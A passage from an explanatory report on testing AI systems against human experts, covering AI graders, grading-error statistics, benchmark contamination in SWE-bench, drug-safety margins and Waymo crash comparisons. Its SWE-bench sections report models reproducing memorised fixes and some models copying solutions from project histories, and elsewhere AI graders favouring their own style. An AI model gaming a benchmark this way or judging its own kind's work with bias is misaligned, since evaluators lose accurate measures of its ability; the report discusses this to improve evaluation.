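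Models with the Limbic Layer scored higher than both the ordinary models and the human therapists. Their average was 43% above that of the ordinary models, and 74.3% of their sessions beat what the company calls the top 10% of human sessions. If this means the score that only a tenth of human sessions reached, equally skilled therapists would beat it about 10% of the time. (Intelligibberish turned this into a claim that the AI was rated above 74% of the top human sessions, which is a different result.)

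The participants were less impressed than the clinicians. Their ratings of the AI were "statistically indistinguishable" from their ratings of human therapists, which the company calls "parity" in its summary. Without a confidence interval and an equivalence margin, that result doesn't show the two were equally good.

Conducting therapy by text made it possible to blind the participants, but it also changed the comparator. A therapist who is typing can't hear a shaky voice or notice that a patient looks away, and typing speed matters too. The trial is therefore a fair test for services that offer therapy by text, but a weaker one for therapy in general. The result also depends on how skilled the human therapists were, and the summary doesn't include how many took part.

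One session can show whether a therapist asks good questions, explains a technique and avoids saying anything harmful, but not whether a patient comes back, practises the technique at home or recovers. The Hemingway Report's *AI Outperforms Human Therapists in Text-Based CBT Delivery* concluded that AI seems able to do therapy, at least for delivering CBT, but the trial supports the narrower claim that clinicians judged the AI's sessions to be better CBT.

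To study longer-term results, Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users of the company's app. About 52% of those with the most exposure to the Limbic Layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But the study didn't randomise exposure, and people who work hardest at their therapy may both use the app more and recover more often. Some users were also seeing a human therapist in Britain's National Health Service, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the recovery was due to the AI.

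### AI models as graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use AI models to grade instead. A model can judge thousands of answers in the time an expert takes to make one GDPval comparison, but blinding a model involves different problems from blinding an expert.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If one grader chose a winner and the other called a tie, that counted as half an agreement. Two graders tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the experts' agreement with each other was about 21 points above chance, and the automatic grader's agreement with them was about 16 points above, roughly a quarter less.

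An AI grader's rate of agreement with experts doesn't show whether it is biased towards the AI's work. If the grader disagrees with experts on 28 of 100 comparisons, it may favour the AI's work in 14 and the human's in 14, which leaves the overall result unchanged. Or it may favour the AI's work in all 28, which raises the AI's win rate by 28 percentage points. Researchers should therefore report how the grader changes the win rate as well as how often it agrees with experts.

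GPT-5 agreed less with experts when it judged work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often prefer their own answers, and Epoch AI likewise found models preferring their own output to better human work. Removing names doesn't prevent this preference, because a model may favour a familiar style without knowing whose it is. But experts also agreed less with each other about strong models' work, so GPT-5's lower agreement doesn't prove favouritism.

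Zeinali and colleagues took more precautions. Their grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared work without names, and each side came first equally often. They also tried graders from Anthropic and OpenAI, and any two of the three AI graders gave exactly the same verdict in 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons. This agreement doesn't show that the graders were right, since they may share a bias, such as one toward long answers. Gemini agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, with an interval from about 55% to 84%.

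Those 32 comparisons all involved GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The five models tested also included Google's Gemma 4 31B, whose style may be closer to that of a Google grader. Checking Gemma's work would have been a better test for favouritism.

Balancing the order corrects a preference for whichever answer comes first. Suppose the AI's work deserves to win half the time, but it wins 60% of comparisons when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. With a balanced order, it averages the correct 50%. Balancing doesn't correct a preference for longer answers or for the grader's own style. It also doesn't help if a grader always picks the first answer, because every model would then score 50%. Showing the grader each pair in both orders reveals this problem, but if researchers then record contradictory verdicts as ties, they raise the win-or-tie rate.

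### When participants should know

Outside a trial, most patients will know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI system. Their trust or distrust may affect what they say and whether they follow the advice they get. If a clinic wants to know what will happen when it offers patients a therapist they know is an AI, a trial that hides this from participants leaves out part of the effect the clinic needs to measure.

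Suppose people rate written advice on a ten-point scale, and researchers vary both who wrote it and what the label says:

| | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Written by a human | 6.0 | 7.0 |

When both pieces of advice carry the same label, AI or human, the AI's advice scores half a point higher, which is what a blinded trial would find. With honest labels, it scores half a point lower, 6.5 against 7.0. Both results are correct, but only the second includes the effect of knowing the source. *AI Agents Are Coming*, a review of AI in mental health care, cites experiments in which blinded evaluators preferred AI responses to advice from mental health experts. A developer can learn from those experiments that the responses are good, but not how patients will react when they know the responses come from an AI.

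Researchers can put false labels on written advice and explain the deception afterwards. Misleading a distressed patient for months about their therapist would be much harder to defend.

Some comparisons make it impossible to blind participants. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial in which distressed university students had lower anxiety scores with a conversational AI platform than with face-to-face group therapy. The students knew which treatment they were getting, so the result includes the effects of the platform's convenience, the discomfort of talking in a group and the students' opinions of machines. A university choosing between the two services needs to know the combined effect of these factors.

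The main risk of an unblinded trial is that participants' opinions of their treatment affect their reports more than they affect their health. A student who hoped for a human therapist but was assigned an AI may rate the same anxiety as worse. Investigators can reduce this risk by adding outcomes that depend less on opinion, such as hospital admissions, or by using interviewers who don't know which treatment a participant received, like the researchers who telephoned patients in the Nairobi trial.

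Attitudes toward AI also change, so an unblinded result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Patients who distrust AI therapists in 2026 may be used to them by 2030, or may have heard of more cases of harm. If investigators record what participants think of AI before the trial starts, later readers can judge whether the result still applies to their own patients.

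## Checking that the test could detect a difference

Blinded graders who favour neither side can still make mistakes. If they make enough of them, good and poor work will get similar scores, and an AI system may pass as non-inferior to doctors even if its work is worse. A trial's ability to detect a difference that exists is called assay sensitivity.

Drug regulators worry most about whether a trial could detect a difference when the trial is testing for non-inferiority. When patients skip their pills or investigators measure results badly, two treatments tend to look more alike than they are. This hurts the sponsor of a superiority trial, whose drug fails to beat the comparator, but it can help the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial. The FDA warns that "sloppiness" biases non-inferiority trials towards success. Under US regulations since 1985, sponsors who claim that two drugs are similar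 should assess whether their study could have detected a difference, because similar results may mean that neither drug worked.

When a trial finds a difference, ICH's guideline on control groups, which the FDA issues in the United States, treats that finding as proof of assay sensitivity, meaning that the trial could detect a real difference. This reasoning assumes that the trial's faults don't favour one side.

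### How grading errors shrink a gap

Suppose graders mark answers right or wrong and flip a random fraction e of the marks. If p is the true share of correct answers, they will mark as correct

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

The first e is the same in both arms, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The observed difference is therefore (1 − 2e) times the true difference.

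If doctors are right in 90% of cases, an AI system is right in 80%, and e is 0.2, the doctors score 74% and the system 68%. The 10-point gap has shrunk to 6. With 5,000 cases per arm, the 95% interval would run from about −7.8 to −4.2, so the system would pass at a margin of 8 points. With correct grades, it would run from −11.4 to −8.6, and the system would fail. Adding cases makes the false pass more likely. (In a small trial, the extra noise can instead make the interval too wide for anything to pass.)

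The same errors make superiority harder to show. Investigators would need 262 cases per arm with correct grades, or about 1,200 with the faulty ones, to have a 90% chance of showing that these doctors beat the system. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial of 2,512 patients in which software would search medical records for discussions of patients' goals. The smallest difference the trial could detect would be 5.4 points with perfect software, and between 9 and 10 points if the software were wrong about 20% of the records with such discussions and 20% of those without.

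The distortion can be much worse when the margin is a ratio and the event is rare. In *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, Grint, White and colleagues (2026) simulated trials of a new vaccine that allowed 25% more infections than the old one, exactly the margin. The vaccine should have passed in 2.5% of trials. When the infection test was 95% accurate for both infected and uninfected children, it passed in 27.8% of trials if the old vaccine's infection rate was 8%, and in 96.8% if the rate was 2%. At the lower rate, most positive results are false. These false positives occur about equally in both arms, so they shrink the measured ratio of infections from 1.25 to about 1.07.

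Errors that differ between the arms are less predictable. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six language models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and compared how often they made up facts under different prompts. The automatic scorer looked good overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. In a separate check of two prompts, it found a difference of 9.3 points where a second rater found 2.3. (The second rater was also a language model, so its labels may be wrong too.)

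A grader who is easily impressed by fluent writing could distort a comparison between AI and doctors. If the grader accepts 60% of the AI's wrong answers but none of the doctors', an AI that is right 80% of the time will score 92% and appear to beat doctors who are right 90% of the time.

Investigators can correct the scores if they know the grader's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, where q₁ is the share of right answers that the grader accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

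true score = (observed score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the system that scored 68%, this gives (0.68 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6, or the correct 80%. But the correction also divides the uncertainty by 0.6, so the interval for the difference becomes −13 to −7, and the system no longer passes with a margin of 8 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when the denominator is small, as it is for a grader who does little better than chance. The error rates are also uncertain. Crayton estimated them from 48 checked answers per prompt, and one corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

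### Easy cases, tired people and missing answers

Easy test cases can also hide a difference. Suppose everyone gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and doctors solve 80 of the other 100 while an AI system solves 50. The scores are then 98% and 95%, and the interval for the difference runs from about −4.6 to −1.4 points. The system passes at a 5-point margin despite trailing by 30 points on the hard cases. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. It is a flaw if real cases are harder than the test cases, but if nine in ten real cases are equally easy, 3 points is the true average shortfall.

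A finer scale can help a test detect a difference. The EMA recommends sensitive endpoints for equivalence and relative efficacy, and advises against reducing a continuous measure to success or failure. A pass mark can hide the difference between an adequate treatment plan and an excellent one.

Unmotivated participants lower only the human arm's score. Suppose doctors would answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly if they tried, but they guess on a fifth of them to finish sooner. Their score falls to 82%, and an AI system that also scores 82% looks equal to them. A system that scores 86% looks superior, so a finding of superiority doesn't rule out this fault.

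The effect of errors in the answer key depends on the type of question. With yes-or-no questions, each error marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so the 1 − 2e formula applies if the errors are random. With many possible diagnoses, a wrong answer will rarely match a wrong key, so the gap shrinks by a factor closer to 1 − e. If the key is wrong in 10% of cases, a system that is always right scores only 90%. The distortion is worse if the key came from doctors like those in the trial, because the human arm then gets credit for sharing their mistakes.

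Counting missing results as ties shrinks the measured gap between the AI and humans. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons, graders prefer the human's work in 420 and the AI's in 280, and never return the other 300. The AI trails by 20 points among the completed comparisons, but by only 14 if the missing ones count as ties. The EMA similarly warns against filling in missing values in both arms from the same distribution, which makes the arms' results more similar. Results that are missing because the AI system crashed should count as failures.

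### Test cases in the training data

A model's score rises if it has seen the test cases in training. If a system is right on 80% of new cases but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, it scores 85%. That halves its shortfall against doctors who score 90%, from 10 points to 5, and makes it appear better than doctors who score 82%.

A test that separates experts from novices can still overrate a model that has memorised the answers. This fault is different from poor assay sensitivity, and fixing it requires new cases or cases that have never been public. Better grading won't help, because the memorised answers are correct.

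### SWE-bench Verified

One well-known programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had both faults. It consists of 500 repair jobs from public Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers had screened a larger set for bad tasks. A model gets the code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix that passes automatic tests it can't see. AI companies routinely reported scores on the benchmark when they released models.

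OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark). OpenAI chose these tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks.

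In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't. One test accepted only fixes containing a function called get_annotation, a name the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs, though its description covered only one of them.

A model that solved all the tasks except these 82 would score about 84%. The best reported score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the leading models were already close to that ceiling. Two models of quite different ability could both have scored just over 80%, and a buyer might have concluded that they were equally good.

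Exposure in training, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original human fixes for some tasks, in Gemini's case from the task's ID alone.

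After that, a lead of a few points could reflect better programming or better memory, and a tie could mean that the models were equally skilled or that both had reached the benchmark's ceiling. OpenAI stopped reporting the score. The benchmark is no better for comparing models with people. The original programmers' fixes are guaranteed to pass, because the tests came from the same code changes. Another engineer working only from the description would fail many of the overly strict tests, as a model would, but would have no chance of remembering the answer.

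Changes in the test software also affected comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its tools and token limits. Anyone who compared a new model's score with an older model's score from before the upgrade would have credited the new model with some of the gain the upgrade produced. Epoch retested key models and by default shows only results from the new version.

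OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests are too lenient. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, describes a task whose tests were too lenient. The program was supposed to let users register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so a program that still required an address could pass. Lenient tests also hide differences, because careful and careless programmers get the same mark.

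Models had nonetheless reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. Lenient tests and cheating could each explain some of those passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

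### Adding an arm that should lose

The most direct check on assay sensitivity is a third arm that investigators already know to be worse. In a drug trial this is the placebo. In a test of diagnosis, it could be medical students or an older AI model. Suppose earlier studies found students 15 points behind doctors. The new trial can then produce these patterns:

| Doctors against students | AI against the others | How to read it |
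|---|---|---|
| Doctors lead by about 15 points | Within the margin of the doctors | Non-inferiority is credible |
| Doctors lead by about 15 points | Clearly better than the doctors | The AI is superior, unless it had seen the cases |
| Doctors lead by about 15 points | Behind the doctors by more than the margin, ahead of the students | The AI is worse than doctors but better than students |
| Doctors lead by about 15 points | Level with the students or behind them | The AI lacks most or all of the doctors' advantage |
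| Doctors lead by about 15 points | Interval for AI minus doctors includes the margin | The trial was too small to decide |
| No clear lead | Level with both | The test may be unable to detect anything, so the result shows nothing |
| No clear lead | Clearly better than both | The AI may be superior, but the doctors may not have tried |
| No clear lead | Clearly worse than both | The AI did worse, but the doctors' missing lead needs an explanation |

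If the doctors lead by much less than 15 points, the result is harder to interpret. The FDA defines assay sensitivity as the ability to detect a difference of a specified size, and a test that can detect a difference of 15 points may still miss one of 5. If the doctors lead by only 9 points, random grading errors with e = 0.2 could be the reason. A true shortfall of 8 points would then appear as only 4.8 points, so the system that trailed by an observed 6 points would no longer pass. This adjustment is rough, because ceiling effects and lack of effort don't shrink every gap by the same proportion.

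Researchers have to recruit and pay students, although the student group could be smaller than the others, as ICH notes for placebo arms. Students can safely diagnose written cases, but a trial can't knowingly assign seriously ill patients to people who will treat them badly. An older model costs almost nothing to run. Testing one can reveal bad grading or cases that are too easy, but it can't show whether the doctors made an effort.

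### Cheaper checks

Investigators can test the graders by taking 100 good answers, changing a drug dose or a diagnosis in each, and mixing them with the real work. If graders accept 20 of the altered answers, they miss about 20% of such errors, give or take 8 percentage points. A matching set of answers known to be right would show how often graders reject good work. Both sets should include human and AI writing, since Crayton's results show that one overall error rate can hide large differences between arms. Most of the effort goes into grading the extra answers and inventing realistic mistakes. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the graders will look better than they are.

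Investigators can also include cases of known difficulty, such as some that nearly all specialists solved in an earlier study and some that only half solved. If everyone now solves both kinds, the test has probably become too easy or the answers have leaked. This method requires earlier results on the same cases, and investigators have to keep those cases private after the earlier study.

Checking the cases themselves takes more work. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI used software and AI agents for much of the search, but the human reviewers judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 for the agents.

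Comparing the human arm with earlier studies is the check that takes the least extra work, because the constancy assumption already requires it. The EMA wants sponsors to plan this comparison in the protocol and to include the spread of results, the mix of patients, departures from the protocol and the amount of missing data as well as the average. An average similar to that of earlier studies can be misleading, because easier cases may offset less effort.

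When assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start and a placebo arm isn't feasible, the EMA suggests a superiority trial may be the only option. A company in that position would have to show that its AI system beats doctors. It would still need to use cases the system hasn't seen and give the doctors a reason to try.

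## Comparing harm from AI with harm from people

A trial that can detect a difference in accuracy may still miss a difference in harm. An accuracy score gives every mistake the same weight, but mistakes differ in how much damage they do, who suffers it and whether anyone can catch them in time.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose nurses and an AI system each sort 10,000 messages from patients, and each label 95% of them correctly:

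| | Nurses | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Routine messages marked urgent | 450 | 400 |
| Urgent messages marked routine | 50 | 100 |
| Missed urgent messages that nobody catches in time | 20 | 70 |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | 2 | 7 |

Although the system and the nurses are equally accurate overall, the system misses twice as many urgent messages. Colleagues notice 60% of the nurses' misses, perhaps because an unsure nurse leaves a note, but only 30% of the system's. If one in ten uncaught misses puts a patient in hospital, the system's misses cause 3.5 times as many admissions as the nurses' do.

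The expected harm from each type of mistake is the number of mistakes, times the chance that nobody catches one, times the average harm from an uncaught mistake. For the system's missed messages, that is 100 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 admissions. The system also raises 50 fewer false alarms, which saves staff some time, and someone has to judge whether the time saved is worth five more admissions.

The total doesn't show which patients are harmed. Suppose 1,000 of the messages are in a language other than English. The nurses' 20 uncaught misses are spread evenly across the messages, so two affect these patients. If 40 of the system's 70 misses affect them, they face 20 times the risk they faced with nurses, while the risk to everyone else rises by two thirds. Investigators who expect such a pattern need enough messages from that group to detect it.

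### Non-inferior safety

Drug regulators test for harm separately from benefit. In its draft guideline, the EMA defines non-inferior safety as a finding that a treatment does not lead to "an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse drug reaction". The sponsor may compare the treatment with another drug, a placebo or no treatment.

Because a higher number is now worse, the upper end of the confidence interval must be below the margin. The margin is the largest rise in risk that people would accept, and the EMA wants sponsors to justify it on clinical grounds. In the triage example, the practices might accept one more avoidable admission per 10,000 messages. The system caused five more, so it would fail on safety no matter how accurate it was.

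Sponsors can state the margin as a difference or as a ratio. A ratio of 1.5 allows one more injury per 1,000 patients if the usual risk is 2 in 1,000, but ten more if the usual risk is 2 in 100. The choice also matters when investigators miss some injuries. If they record only half the injuries in each arm, true risks of 4% and 2% look like 2% and 1%. The ratio is still 2, but the difference has halved, so a harmful system may stay within a margin stated as a difference. False alarms shrink the ratio instead, as they did in simulated vaccine trials by Grint and colleagues.

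### The heart limits for diabetes drugs

The best-known margin for harm came from concerns about rosiglitazone, a drug that lowers blood sugar. As Turner (2020) recounts in *FDA’s New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*, researchers pooled earlier trials in 2007 and found that patients on the drug had 1.43 times the odds of a heart attack, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.98. Critics objected to the methods, and Turner told an FDA hearing that the analysis deserved no weight. The FDA kept the drug on the market, but in December 2008 it set limits for every new diabetes drug.

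The limits applied to the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could usually sell the drug but had to run a large trial afterwards to show that it was below 1.3. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, a ratio of 1.8 means 16 more events per 1,000 patients a year, and 1.3 means six more.

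The two stages exist because evidence about rare harm builds up slowly. By the usual sample-size calculation, a company with a harmless drug needs about 120 events to have a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 610 to rule out 1.3. Asking for 610 events before approval would have kept useful drugs from patients for years.

The FDA withdrew the limits in March 2020. It explains in *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) that none of the trials had found a higher risk of events caused by blocked arteries, and some had found a lower one. According to AJMC, under the draft that replaced the limits, the FDA no longer asks every company to rule out a specific degree of risk. Turner reports that it instead asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. Those trials must also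 include set numbers of people with kidney disease, people with heart disease and people over 65.

Companies ran the trials because of the limits, and one trial showed that the drug empagliflozin protects the heart, which led the FDA to approve it for that purpose in 2016, so the money was not all wasted. The FDA was able to relax its rule after a decade of reassuring results, but most uses of AI have no such record. A health system could copy the two stages by using a triage system in a few practices once the data rule out a large rise in avoidable admissions, then expanding it only when they rule out a small one. It could also copy the 2020 draft by requiring a minimum number of messages from frail patients or in other languages.

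### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A new drug may cause liver failure even if none of the 1,500 patients who take it for a year suffers it. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that when none of n patients has an adverse event, the upper 95% confidence limit for its risk is about 3/n. For 1,500 patients, that limit is 1 in 500.

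This "rule of three" follows from the chance of seeing no events. If each case carries a risk p, the chance of no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher risk, investigators would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one event. The rule works for n above about 30. It allows a one-sided error of 5%. Drug regulators prefer 2.5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n.

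The same reasoning shows how far driverless cars must travel before anyone can compare deaths. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. A fleet with no deaths would need 3 ÷ 1.10 × 100 million, or about 273 million miles, to show that its rate is lower. A single death would raise that to about 430 million. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, the estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, which would require 294 million miles without a death. (The rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than for the full year, so 1.10 may be the fairer figure.)

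These figures are rough, because the national rate is an external control that includes rural roads and freeways. It also counts deaths, which aren't independent events because one crash can kill several people. Driverless Future criticised researchers at the RAND Corporation for counting deaths, and put the distance at 291 million miles when counting fatal crashes. RAND's figure was 275 million, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

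*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that self-driving cars were safe, because test fleets would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. The robotaxi company Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. But it drove most of those miles as a working taxi service, so much of the evidence arrived after the public had been exposed to the risk.

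Even at that distance, Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths. It doesn't publish them separately but combines them with injuries in the category "serious injury or worse," so readers can't assume there were none. If there had been none, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate.

### Waymo and human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo reports these rates through June 2026 for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, counting crashes whoever was at fault:

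| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction is between about 79% and 85%. If the estimate for human drivers is right, this result shows superiority, so it doesn't need a non-inferiority margin.

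Waymo took that figure from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo couldn't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to whichever side drives more at those hours.

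Waymo also had to correct for crashes that people never report. Driverless car companies have to report even minor injuries, but NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the police-recorded rate by 0.68 corrects for this. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The reduction based on the human airbag rate, which has no such correction, is also 82%.

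Counting crashes in which an airbag opens also avoids a problem with injury rates. Robotaxis often drive empty between fares, and a crash is less likely to injure someone when fewer people are involved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this can artificially lower the injury rate. Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, so empty cars can't explain the difference in airbag crashes.

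The comparator is everyone who drives in those counties, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so the result doesn't show that the cars are safer than an alert, sober driver. Waymo has used a model of such a driver in other research, but says it can't compute a comparable crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive while alert and sober. It also cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, that covered 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than a somewhat tougher comparator, people driving recent-model cars.

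Waymo did the main analysis itself. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and its data are public, but the company still had to make many choices. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own choices in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

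The agreement on injuries is reassuring, but Waymo probably counted the IIHS miles too, so this is probably a second analysis of some of the same driving. The 68% reduction also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. If they had classed 30 more crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been about 53%.

Results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, the IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers, while Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes. They measured different outcomes over different years, and Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood also affects its figure for human drivers, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes to the gap. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little by 2024, the IIHS found that it had 4% more crashes than human drivers.

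Waymo's cars also tend to have different kinds of crashes than people do. They had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 that people would have had, but the reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169. An IIHS researcher told Claims Journal (2026) that Waymo's cars had never run off the road into trees and got into "less egregious types of crashes". TechSpot also reports that a larger share of their crashes happened in the dark, which may only be because they do more of their driving at night.

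IIHS president David Harkey concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The comparison excludes freeways, where people have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to the Inquirer. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The result applies only to Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage and outsiders can't calculate their crash rates without it.

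### California's freeway ban

By then, Waymo had begun driving on freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that another Waymo had tried to pass highway patrol cars blocking Interstate 280 earlier that month. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

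Neither incident involved an injury or a collision, so a crash rate would not have counted them even if it had included freeways. The department acted because cars kept driving into places where people were working. The 82% figure concerns injuries on other roads, so it is consistent with the department's decision.

The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety. If ten cars drove into construction zones and hurt no one, the chance of injury per incursion could still be as high as 26% (the exact 95% upper bound, since ten is too few for the rule of three). Regulators who wait for injuries before they act are relying on harm to workers for their evidence.

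Incursions into closed lanes are a surrogate for harm, though, and people make them too. To say whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers, someone would have to count incursions per million freeway miles for both. The department cited the danger to workers and the repeated incidents, not a comparison with human drivers, and a regulator doesn't need that comparison to order a company to fix a known hazard.

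### When every copy makes the same mistake

Three self-driving cars that enter the same road closure have probably not made three independent mistakes. They run the same software, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the next. Human drivers also make mistakes together, as when they follow each other into the wrong lane, but each relies on their own judgment.

Statisticians measure the effect with a variance inflation factor. If m decisions have errors with a correlation of r between any two of them, the variance of the total number of errors is larger than for independent decisions by a factor of

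1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 triage decisions a day and is wrong 2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.01 between errors on any two decisions. The correlation multiplies the variance in daily errors by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The average is still 20 errors a day, but the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 14.7. A day with 50 errors, which would almost never happen if the decisions were independent, is now only about two standard deviations above the average. If 20 nurses make 50 of these decisions each, with the same error rate, and only errors by the same nurse are correlated, also at 0.01, the variance is multiplied by 1.49 and the standard deviation is 5.4.

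Errors can do more harm when they cluster on a few days than when they are spread evenly. Suppose staff can catch and correct 20 errors a day. A trial arm that makes exactly 20 every day harms no one. One that makes none for 49 days and 1,000 on the fiftieth has the same average, but 980 of its errors get through.

Correlation also weakens the evidence that a system is safe. With a factor of 11, the 1,000 decisions carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. If none of the 1,000 had caused harm, the upper limit for the risk would be roughly 3/91, or 3.3%, instead of 0.3%.

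Correlated errors also make second opinions less useful. If two doctors each miss 10% of cancers and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 1%. If two copies of a model each miss 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same 5.5%. A hospital that uses one copy to check another therefore gets much less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

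Defenders of automation can answer that one update can also fix a shared fault in every copy of a model, while retraining one nurse doesn't improve the others' work. A company can take all its self-driving cars off freeways just as quickly, but no authority could remove every human driver who is bad at construction zones within a week. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that after the ban the company stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had allowed them, including those outside California.

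How much this helps depends on how soon someone notices the fault. If an update makes a system miss ten more urgent messages a day and engineers fix it within a week, 70 patients are affected. If nurses share a bad habit that causes one miss a day for a year, 365 patients are affected. But if nobody notices the system's fault for two months, it affects about 600. People can easily see a car in a construction zone, but they may not discover a missed cancer for years.

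The correction also has to work. Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars handle construction zones, and the department noted that the November incursion happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes. An update can spread a new fault as quickly as it removes an old one. Companies can limit that risk by releasing each update to a few cars or clinics first, so that fewer copies share an undiscovered fault.

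## Showing that AI falls short of experts at dangerous tasks

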